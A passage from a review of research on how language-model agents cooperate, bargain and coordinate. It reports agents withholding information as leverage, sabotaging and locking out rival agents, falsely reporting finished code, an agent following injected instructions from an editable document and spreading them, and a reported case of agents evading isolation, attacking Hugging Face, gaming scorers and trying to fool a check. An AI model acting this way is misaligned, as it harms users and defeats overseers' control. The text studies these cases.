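An agent's assigned personality may also affect whether it relies too much on others. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 against five scripted opponents in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the fishing fleets' payoffs. They first gave each model a personality questionnaire, on which all three scored about 4.2 to 4.3 out of 5 for agreeableness. They then put each model's questionnaire scores in its prompt, either unchanged or with one score replaced by a 1 or a 5.

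With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. None of the other traits had such a strong and consistent effect. The payoffs show what an agent gains or loses from a fixed habit over ten rounds:

| Opponent | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 |
| Always defects | 0 | 10 |
| Chooses at random | 15 | 30 |
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 14 |
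| Grim trigger | 30 | 14 |

Constant defection averages 23.6 points across the five opponents, and constant cooperation averages 21. An agent playing Tit for Tat would average about 24.2, because it would cooperate with the partners that reward cooperation and limit its losses against the others. The ranking would change with a different mix of opponents, but an agent that can tell partners apart doesn't have to choose between being exploited and never cooperating.

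When the prompt included their own scores, the older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, cooperated more with the opponents that always defected or chose at random, and earned less. GPT-5 became more cooperative with the three opponents that started out cooperating, but hardly changed its behaviour towards the constant defector. Without the scores, GPT-5 had often defected in the last round, as the theory predicts for a game of known length, but with them it almost always cooperated in that round, giving up 2 points even though the opponent had no later round in which to retaliate.

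The players exchanged no messages, so the effect was intrapersonal. The prompt gave only numerical scores, without harsh adjectives like those Keluskar and colleagues used, but a model may still treat a score of 1 as a reason to defect.

In an earlier study, *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025), Ong and colleagues strengthened or weakened each personality trait by changing the internal activations of Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, rather than by giving it direct instructions about personality during the game. According to Sakai and colleagues' summary, more agreeable and conscientious agents cooperated more, but others exploited them more and their payoffs fell. The similar result makes it less likely that the link between agreeableness and exploitation comes only from how a model interprets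 a prompt.

### Apologies, compensation and gossip

An agent that has betrayed its partner can apologise. Apologising carries no penalty, so an agent that plans to defect again can do it too. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cooperation follows when language models apologise. It used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, which are much newer than most models tested in this field.

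The researchers told two copies of a model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to offer an apology of at most 30 words, and gave a reason such as remorse or repairing trust. The two then saw each other's decisions and chose whether to cooperate. Because the researchers set the earlier outcome, they could compare how each model responded to the same offence.

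Apologies did not reliably predict an agent's later moves. Claude apologised even after both sides had cooperated. Mistral apologised after its opponent had exploited it, but went on defecting even when the opponent cooperated.

In a second experiment, an agent could attach compensation to its apology. Payoffs were penalties, so lower was better. An agent that defected alone received 0 points and its victim received 10, but the defector could compensate by taking on 5 of the victim's points, leaving both with 5. After one agent had defected alone, an apology with compensation was followed by mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not for Claude and Mistral.

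Compensation should be more credible than words, since an insincere agent would also have to pay it. But the agents chose whether to pay, so the ones that did might have cooperated anyway. Both players also used the same model, which makes it hard to tell whether GPT-5.5 is better at apologising or more willing to forgive. Each condition had only ten runs, and the experiment ended after the next choice, so it couldn't show whether the repaired cooperation lasted.

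*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) includes scenarios that could show whether an agent treats words differently from actions. In one, a partner that defected earlier has apologised. In another, the partner has cooperated for two rounds to show that it wants to rebuild trust. An agent that forgives the first partner as readily as the second gives an apology the same weight as cooperation, even though only cooperation requires giving up some payoff.

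Agents that never meet again can't retaliate or make amends, but they can warn others. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies this in a donation game, where an agent can give up some of its own payoff to help another. The agents are self-interested and can gossip in public. No pair meets more than once, so an agent has a reason to help only if others will hear about its behaviour and treat it accordingly. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), which reviews the study, gossip can sustain cooperation if agents read it before deciding whom to help.

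Gossip is also cheap talk, and a false accusation could drive partners away from an honest agent. But accurate gossip makes an agent's conduct matter more than its conversational style. In the MIT tournament, a charming agent that cheated could start afresh with every opponent, but with accurate gossip, later opponents would know about its cheating.

### The same promise in a different tone

None of these experiments varied the tone of a promise while keeping its content fixed. The closest evidence comes from Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, where one-word messages, too short to have much tone, produced 96.7% cooperation. A warmer message could have added at most 3.3 percentage points.

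Longer messages may help more in other games. Lore and Heydari found that single words made play steadier in 13 of 24 combinations, and full sentences did so in 17. In some larger networks, where each of 50 agents sent one message to all its neighbours, play was less steady with single words than with no messages. But a sentence can carry conditions and reasons as well as courtesy, so any advantage may come from its content.

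Models may respond to the form of a message. In one first-round trial with El Mir and colleagues' liar, every player had signalled "stag" in some form, but GPT-4o's reasoning treated differences in capitalisation as a possible sign of uncertainty, and it hunted hare. This is only one example, and a model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused its choice, but it suggests that a trivial difference in form could stop a group from cooperating.

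In theory, tone should matter little when agents have a reason to lie, because a liar can sound as warm as an honest agent. It might matter more when their interests align and the listener only doubts whether the speaker has understood the plan. Researchers could test both cases with a scripted agent that makes the same promise warmly or curtly and keeps it at a set rate.

Under Aumann's payoffs, compared with hunting rabbits, a listener that relies on a promise gains 1 point if the sender keeps it and loses 7 if the sender breaks it. Relying on promises gains 0.2 points on average if senders keep 90% of them, but loses 0.6 if they keep 80%. A warm tone that made listeners more trusting would help them at 90% and hurt them at 80%, unless it also made senders more likely to keep their word.

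## Why courteous agents still fail to reach shared goals

Agents that are friendly and share a goal can still do badly together. None of the studies in this section gave its agents a hostile personality, yet the agents fell well short of what they could have achieved. They kept useful information to themselves, broke commitments, ignored things they knew, or made concessions and got nothing back. Changing the agents' style would help with some of these problems more than others.

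### Pairs that do worse than one agent

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance agents lose when they have to work together, using mazes on a 6×6 grid. Two agents each received a copy of the maze with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had up to 50 turns to find a route and had to agree on every move. For comparison, one agent working alone received both copies.

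The score measures how far the agents got. If the shortest route has a steps and the agents' last valid position is b steps from the goal, they score (a − b)/a. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone. Distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, tended to decline the most. Pairs of OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88, but pairs of GPT-4.1 scored 0.55 and pairs of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39.

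In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with programming. Two agents each added one feature to the same open-source program. They worked in separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the changes and tested both features. The features were compatible, but they usually required changes to overlapping parts of the code.

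The table shows the share of 652 tasks in which both features worked.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Across all five models, pairs completed 46% fewer tasks than single agents. The paper's own figures for the average loss are 30% in the abstract and 41% after adjusting for task difficulty.

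In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some of this fall was inevitable if each added agent brought another feature that had to work. But if the features failed independently, 69% with two agents would imply about 57% with three and 47% with four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that larger groups also coordinated less well.

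The last two columns of the table are the most relevant to conversational style. Removing every message made no significant difference to the success rate, so making the same messages warmer probably wouldn't either. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs did succeed more often with messages (20% of tasks) than without (14%), because agents that talked were less likely to edit the same lines. That advantage disappeared once software resolved the simpler conflicts. Messages also took up as much as a fifth of the agents' actions, which may have offset their benefits.

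### Information that doesn't reach the other agent

In the mazes, much depended on the opening message. In one published example, o3 began by listing every cell on its map with row and column numbers, and asked about the cells it couldn't see. GPT-4.1-mini began with "Hello!" and described the cells next to the start, but didn't propose a coordinate system. Together, the two models scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In one conversation where o3 spoke second, it partly copied its partner's looser approach and never described its whole map.

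Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write only the opening message before a copy of GPT-4.1-mini took over. This one message substantially raised the score, although o3 had seen only its own half of the maze. Bringing o3 in later to improve a conversation between two weaker agents helped less.

Politeness did not prevent misunderstandings. In one conversation, two Grok-3 agents wrote coordinates in different orders, one with the row first and the other with the column first. The second agent thanked the first for its map and described a wall below the start, but the first agent read the coordinates as a wall to the right. It apologised for proposing a move to the right, which was actually possible, and agreed to move down into the wall.

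Conversational style matters here, but these agents needed precision more than warmth, and they needed to disagree when something didn't fit. Grok-3-mini, which scored 0.90 with a copy of itself, questioned a partner that had misread its own map until the partner corrected the mistake. Similarly, the coding pairs' changes conflicted in 29% of runs when an agent shared a plan in its first message and in 52% when neither did. This is only a correlation, since agents may find it easier to plan early on tasks that are less likely to produce conflicts.

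### Unwilling or unable to help

An agent may also fail to send information that others need. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this in a game played by ten copies of a model for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four of the 100 pieces of information that the agents held between them. A public list showed who had which piece. Agents could request and send pieces for free, and the sender kept a copy. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue, but an agent's own earnings depended only on the tasks it submitted.

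With perfect play, an agent requests its missing pieces in one round and submits both tasks in the next, so ten agents would complete 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in the whole game. A script that followed this plan averaged 204, slightly more because the pieces gradually spread among the agents. o3 averaged 34.4 tasks, or 17% of the script's total, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50%.

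The researchers automated half of the exchange at a time to test whether agents were unwilling to share or unable to do the work. In one version, software requested every missing piece, and the agents only had to decide whether to send what others asked for. A low score here suggests unwillingness. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask for pieces and submit tasks, so a low score suggests inability.

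The researchers also tried two remedies in the ordinary game. In one, they gave agents a three-step protocol, which was to request everything they needed, send whatever others requested, and submit tasks as soon as they could. In the other, they paid agents a $1,000 bonus for each piece they shared, compared with $10,000 for a completed task. All figures in the table are percentages of the script's total, and those for the remedies come from the published percentage changes.

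| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated | With protocol | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 31 | 49 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 63 | 60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 77 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 37 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 69 | 62 |
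| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 81 | 80 |

o3 fits the description of an able but unwilling agent. It did almost perfectly when others were certain to answer, and the bonus nearly tripled its output. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It shared readily, but it did badly when it had to make its own requests, and neither remedy helped it much.

The division between unwillingness and lack of competence is less clear for other models. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, so it seems to have been willing to cooperate. But its output fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests, perhaps because the large number of automatic requests confused it. GPT-5-mini looks unwilling in the automated versions, yet the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. Yadav and colleagues treat it as unwilling in one part of the paper and as lacking competence in another.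 The protocol's effect can't show which is right, because its instructions covered both sharing and how to carry out the tasks.

o3's written reasoning also suggests that it was unwilling. About 39% of its recorded thoughts included plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. But misunderstanding may have played a part. One of o3's thoughts was "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need", although agents kept a copy of everything they sent. o3 also submitted fewer than half of the tasks for which it already had every piece, and withholding doesn't explain that.

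A third remedy hid the other agents' earnings and some public messages. It more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, but only from about 6% to 12% of the script's total, and reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. Seeing other agents' earnings may encourage some models to compete and help others coordinate.

Yadav and colleagues didn't test a friendlier tone. The agents already had instructions to cooperate, and the most effective remedies were to tell them exactly what to do or reward them for doing it. An agent like o3 might share more if its prompt discouraged it from using information as a bargaining chip, but that would change its approach to the task as well as its manner.

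### Promises that failed in the merged code

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs from their coding experiment to find out why the agents had failed. They attributed 21 (42%) to an agent acting as if its partner were not doing something the partner had clearly announced, 16 (32%) to broken commitments, and 13 (26%) to failures of communication, such as unanswered questions. With so few runs, the order of the two largest categories could be due to chance.

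In one broken commitment, an agent promised to add two parameters to code that both features relied on. It later reported, with a tick mark, that it had added both. The merged code contained only one, and the program crashed when the other feature tried to use the missing parameter.

Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, these agents had nothing to gain by lying, because neither feature counted as a success unless both worked. The promises most likely failed because an agent lost track of its work or described changes it hadn't made. Its partner couldn't check these claims, since each agent worked in its own copy of the code.

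A warmer or more confident tone would not make an agent's report more accurate, but it might make a false one more convincing. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that Hao Zhu, one of the researchers, had expected agents that spoke good English to coordinate well, but found that their fluency often hid failures.

Agents could do more to reach shared goals by making their claims easier to check. An agent that has changed a function could paste the function's exact first line into its message so that its partner can write matching code. The researchers also suggest testing the combined code before either agent reports that the work is finished. These measures change what a message contains or the procedure around it, as do the binding commitments that cooperative AI researchers propose.

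Instructions alone may not be enough. Khatua and colleagues' prompt already required agents to share exact line numbers early and to send a final summary. They say that improving the prompt further helped only marginally, but they give no figures. Yadav and colleagues' protocol doubled GPT-5-mini's output, but their task may have been easier. The protocol's three steps covered everything an agent had to do in the information game, while no short list can anticipate every way two pieces of code might clash.

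### Knowledge that agents don't use

Sometimes an agent receives the right information but doesn't act on it. In one coding run, an agent warned its partner that adding the same section of code twice would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. The merged program kept the partner's incorrect version and failed the tests.

Another pair exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, about a function that groups items in a list. They agreed on which lines to edit. One agent correctly said that the function should ignore capitalization by default. The other later reported the opposite default, and neither noticed the contradiction. More messages would have helped only if one agent had compared the two statements.

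The same problem affects bargaining. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had pairs of Qwen3-235B agents negotiate a car sale contract with ten terms, including the price, model, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each agent's score runs from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract). Each row of the table covers 100 negotiations.

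| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.07, which is more than three times the standard error and so unlikely to be chance. The seller's loss of 0.04 is less certain, but there is no sign that the list helped the seller. If the scores cover only completed deals, as they do in the paper's second experiment, counting failed talks as zero increases the seller's loss to about 0.07.

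The agents' written reasoning showed that they had largely understood the lists. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of what informed buyers had written about the seller's main priorities was correct. Informed sellers' accuracy rose more slowly, so weaker understanding may explain part of their poor results.

To help agents reach deals, Cosentino and colleagues required both sides to complete a template before each offer, stating what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the completed deals were no more efficient. A change of tone would probably help even less, because the template at least made agents link each concession to a demand.

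Some newer models do use information about the other side when it is certain. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, a test in which language models negotiate a price with a simulated opponent. The researchers know the opponent's price limit, urgency and attitude, so they can calculate a near-optimal strategy. Claude Opus 4.7 closed only about 1% of the gap between its usual results and that strategy's results when given the best possible probability estimate of these facts, but it closed the whole gap when told the facts themselves. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing in either case.

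### Concessions without a return

In the car negotiations, the buyer and seller often wanted different models, interiors or warranties, and the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of these cases, depending on the term. The average final price differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller gave way on the model or interior and deals where the buyer did, so sellers don't appear to have traded these terms for much more money.

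Across 123 negotiations over a saloon car, the final price closely followed the first price that either side mentioned, a pattern known as anchoring. It had little connection with how much the buyer or seller cared about price. The researchers didn't assign opening prices at random, so they can't say exactly how much of the link is causal.

An agent that gives something away for nothing hurts its principal but not necessarily the joint outcome. In the car negotiations, the combined score rose slightly, from 1.096 when neither side was informed to 1.148 when both were, and the buyer took all of the gain.

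Deal rates don't reveal this kind of problem. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each and measured how much of the available gain each model captured when a deal was possible. If a seller will accept $1,000 and a buyer will pay up to $1,100, a buyer that pays $1,040 captures $60 of the $100 gain, a score of 0.6. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro made a deal in 99.9% of these talks but scored only 0.52 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 made a deal in 99.3% and scored 0.69. The score measures one side's share, so a low score means the other side got more, not that the two together lost value.

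A firmer style might help an agent that concedes too readily. In the MIT tournament, dominant agents earned slightly more per deal in the chair and employment talks. But firmness helps only if the agent still accepts good offers, and many of the agents with harsh personality prompts did not. Telling the agent to ask for something specific in return is much like the template that failed in the car talks, so it may not be a safer alternative.

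TERMS-Bench also offers some evidence that the other side's style affects concessions. The simulated opponent set its price first, and another model then wrote the message around it. Some opponents' messages revealed whether they were conciliatory or aggressive, while others revealed little. All 13 models captured less from the expressive opponents, by 0.009 to 0.063, and the difference was statistically significant for nine of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents conceded too much to warm opponents and reacted badly to pressure.

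This comparison comes closer to isolating tone than the experiments that assigned emotions to bargaining agents, because the opponent's wording never changed the price it had already chosen. However, it compares expressive opponents with reserved ones rather than warm ones with cold ones. The effect is also small compared with the 0.17 gap between Doubao and Claude Opus 4.6, and it shrank for every model tested when the negotiations used real product data from Amazon.

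### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The maze, information-sharing and coding studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may work together better. The maze results offer some support for this, since larger models and those that reason at length usually did better in pairs. The other two studies give less reason to expect it. In the information game, general ability barely correlated with performance (0.16), although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link. In the coding tasks, GPT-5 pairs completed 58% as many tasks as a single GPT-5 agent, while pairs of the much weaker Qwen3-Coder completed 62% as many as a single Qwen3-Coder agent.

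TERMS-Bench included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026. These three models reached a deal in at least 98% of the talks where one was possible, but captured only 61% to 66% of the available gain. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. At least in simple price negotiations against a simulated opponent, these models rarely fail to reach a possible deal, but they still give too much away. The test didn't measure whether they would share information and keep commitments in a team.

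Warmth's main advantage in the MIT tournament was that it led to more deals, and this would matter less for agents that already reach nearly every deal they can. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind every agent in the tournament, reached a deal in only 52% of the feasible talks in TERMS-Bench, compared with 95% to 99.9% for the other twelve models. In the tournament, 50 extra points of warmth multiplied the odds of a deal by about 1.65. For an agent that already agrees in 99% of talks, that would raise the deal rate only to 99.4%. If each extra deal were worth as much as a typical rental deal, the increase would add about 9 points per negotiation, but the warm agent would still give up about 90 points in each deal and so end up worse off. This calculation assumes that the tournament's estimates apply to newer models and that two language models agree as readily as a model and a simulator. Either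 assumption could be wrong.

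## Agents observed in markets and on shared computer systems

Most of the experiments so far gave agents a style or a fixed game to play. In the cases below, agents traded real goods or worked on shared computer systems, and no researcher assigned them a tone. They could quarrel, make peace and help each other in ways nobody had planned. These cases had fewer controls, so it is harder to tell what caused the results.

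### An office market run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market at the company's San Francisco office, in which copies of Claude traded on behalf of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The answers went into the system prompt of that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then haggled in Slack messages without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

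Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but only one counted. In that version and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Because the models were assigned at random, differences between the people or their belongings are unlikely to explain a consistent gap in results.

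Employees chose their agents' negotiating styles, so the styles were not randomly assigned. One employee wanted colleagues to think of him as "nice and not a haggler", while another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude later read the interviews and picked out the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

The table compares the effects of using the stronger model and of giving aggressive instructions. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

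| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points (p = 0.057) | +5.2 percentage points (p = 0.43) |
| Price the seller receives | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) | +$0.95 (p = 0.275) |
| Price the buyer pays | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) |

Half of all items sold for $12 or less, so a gap of two or three dollars is considerable. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. In the market that counted, employees took part in an average of 5.4 deals each, as buyer or seller.

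The stronger agents may have taken those extra deals from other people. The three markets that didn't count averaged about 199 deals, slightly more than the 186 in the all-Opus market that did. Two of the three included Haiku agents, so weaker agents did not obviously reduce the total number of deals.

Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also told Claude to ask for about $26 more. When Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to the $0.95 in the table, which suggests that most of the $6 was not an effect of tone.

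The seller's model could make a large difference to the price of an item. One buyer asked his agent to talk like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", which it did enthusiastically. The agent paid $65 for a folding bicycle when the seller's agent ran on Opus, and $38 for the same bicycle when the seller's agent ran on Haiku.

Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than instructions. The evidence that the model mattered is fairly strong, but the evidence that style did not matter is weaker. The published p-values imply that the estimated effects of aggressive instructions have margins of error of about plus or minus 13 percentage points for sales and $4 for what buyers paid. In the MIT tournament, 50 extra points of warmth could raise an agent's deal rate by 12 percentage points. An effect of that size could have gone undetected in Anthropic's market, as could a saving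 for aggressive buyers as large as the one from using Opus.

### Worse deals that people didn't notice

After the trading, employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Employees with Opus agents were more satisfied by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

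The employees also ranked the four markets by what their agents had bought and sold in each, without knowing which models had produced the results. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If the model made no difference to people's preferences, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

The ranking suggests that a person may not recognise a poor negotiator from its results, though 28 people are too few to show that they were indifferent to the model. Unlike in the MIT tournament, people rated the results themselves, and their ratings still did not reflect the gap in prices.

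A good price also doesn't guarantee a good purchase. One agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. This counts as a success by the usual measures because the agents closed the deal, but Anthropic doubts that a person would have bought the board twice.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Agents on a shared computer system can undo each other's work as well as refuse a deal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which three copies of a model each had instructions to convert the same Python program to a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. They had four hours, and the researchers repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

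The agents soon found that something was interfering with their changes. Whichever model they ran on, they quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage their rivals', for example by shutting down competing programs, blocking accounts or disguising their own software as someone else's. Each countermeasure gave the others more reason to think they were under attack.

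Some agents eventually realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not simply hostile. They left written explanations, apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a person to decide. One agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run was settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed. The remaining runs never settled.

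Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 usually settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, or about 118 of 120.

That figure measures only how the conflict ended. Anthropic reports that the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before resolving the conflict productively. A run counts as a truce if an agent locks out two others, then restores their access and apologises, even though the other users may have lost an hour of work. The models' greater ability to carry out tasks also made them quicker to use force.

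### Whether the apologies made peace

The agents apologised after they had understood the conflict, so the apologies may have resulted from that understanding rather than caused the truce. An agent that learns its rival has different orders has a reason to stop fighting, whether the message is polite or curt. The agents also removed their sabotage when they apologised, which gave the others an action to judge by as well as words, as compensation did in the repeated games.

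Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model considers what the others are trying to do. This is plausible, but the experiment compared models without varying how they spoke. A direct test of style would give one group of agents a plain note about the conflicting orders, a second group the same note with an apology, and a third group no note. If the plain note ended the conflict as often as the apologetic one, the information would be enough without the apology.

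The three agents in each run also used the same model, so an agent that stopped fighting faced two others likely to stop too. A Mythos 5 agent that offered a truce to two Opus 4.6 agents might be locked out, and these results can't show how often that would happen.

### Avoiding conflict by working apart

Fewer conflicts do not always mean better cooperation. In another experiment in the same post, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. In their instructions, the researchers told agents to form teams, assigned the types of team, or put one agent in charge as chief executive. The choice of instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

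The models nevertheless worked together in different ways. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, but their changes often clashed, and the agents abandoned most of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes into the shared program, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files extensively and merged most of their work.

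Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview would score well on a measure of conflict alone because they hardly collaborated. Agents that converse politely but never depend on each other would also score well. The 12-hour experiment is a harder test of cooperation, but every game was poor, so it can't show whether sharing more code led to a better product.

### Believing a liar and ignoring a witness

Anthropic also tested whether agents trust the right sources. In one experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning in its instructions that any scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could notice when one contradicted the others.

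As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the results of a strategy that identified and ignored the liar.

In a second experiment, which required more trust, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but some agents held private facts that showed the other was better. The group could choose well only if those agents shared what they knew and the others took it seriously.

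Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of 400 cases. Groups of the other models were right in only 17% to 36%, worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts favored the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the errors came from the discussion rather than the difficulty of the decision.

Making agents more trusting in general would help with the second problem and worsen the first. A friendly tone would do the same if it made listeners more trusting, but neither experiment varied the tone of the reports. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, which suggests that it was better at judging what it heard, not merely more trusting or more suspicious.

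### Helpful agents and their mistakes

The agents in a third group of observations had more freedom and less reliable software. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and access to a group chat, then invited 20 researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

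In one successful exchange, the researchers asked an agent called Doug to teach another agent, Mira, how to download research papers, which Doug had already learned to do. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked its requests. Mira reported exactly what had gone wrong, and Doug suggested a different address that worked. Mira's precise reports seem to have helped more than the friendly tone both agents kept throughout.

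Doug and Mira also warned each other about risks. When a researcher asked both to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later told Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira accepted the criticism, asked their owner for guidance and agreed to be more careful.

The two agents' agreement was less useful when both relied on the same evidence. A researcher emailed them, posing as their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents rightly suspected a trick, but they checked by asking the chat account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes. Each then treated the other's agreement as further confirmation, although neither had independent evidence.

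In another case, a researcher told two Kimi agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, or roughly 45,000 words. They also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for. The exchange used little computation, but two agents that always reply with another question have no natural reason to stop.

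Ash could also be too helpful. A researcher persuaded it to adopt rules from an online document that he could edit, then added harmful instructions to the document. Ash followed them and sent the document's link to another agent without being asked. The willingness to share that had helped Doug and Mira could therefore also spread an attack.

Shapira and colleagues looked for weaknesses but did not estimate how common they are. One success or failure is enough to show that an agent can behave in a certain way. To learn whether a friendlier or more guarded style makes the behaviour more likely, researchers would have to repeat the same situation many times with different styles. They would also have to limit human help, since people prompted most of these agents' actions.

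### Agents that risked their own tasks for the group

A much larger group formed in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

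Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for another way to make the automated scorer pass them. Some ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own chances, such as damaging their own task to see how the system would respond. Several ended their runs this way after sending the others useful information.

In its reasoning, one agent called such a contribution altruistic because it would no longer be running when the others benefited. But many of the volunteers had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of time, and some volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own scores. One recruiter told an agent that it would lose nothing and could save hundreds of others, then asked it to "please honor" its commitment. The message pressured the agent but also appealed to its incentives.

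The agent that first proposed one of these experiments hesitated over a riskier version when its own turn came, because it might fail its task for too little benefit. The group was also trying to fool a check on its methods that OpenAI had never switched on, so at least some of the sacrifices served no purpose.

The agents cooperated with very little ordinary conversation. The published messages are mostly abbreviations joined by underscores, with an occasional "please" or "congrats". The agents relied more on rules. They marked shared files as belonging to one agent, asked others to hold off, and allowed time for objections before a risky step. In one case, a team waited, announced a countdown and then replaced a missing file whose owner had stopped responding. The owner later thanked the team. In another, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

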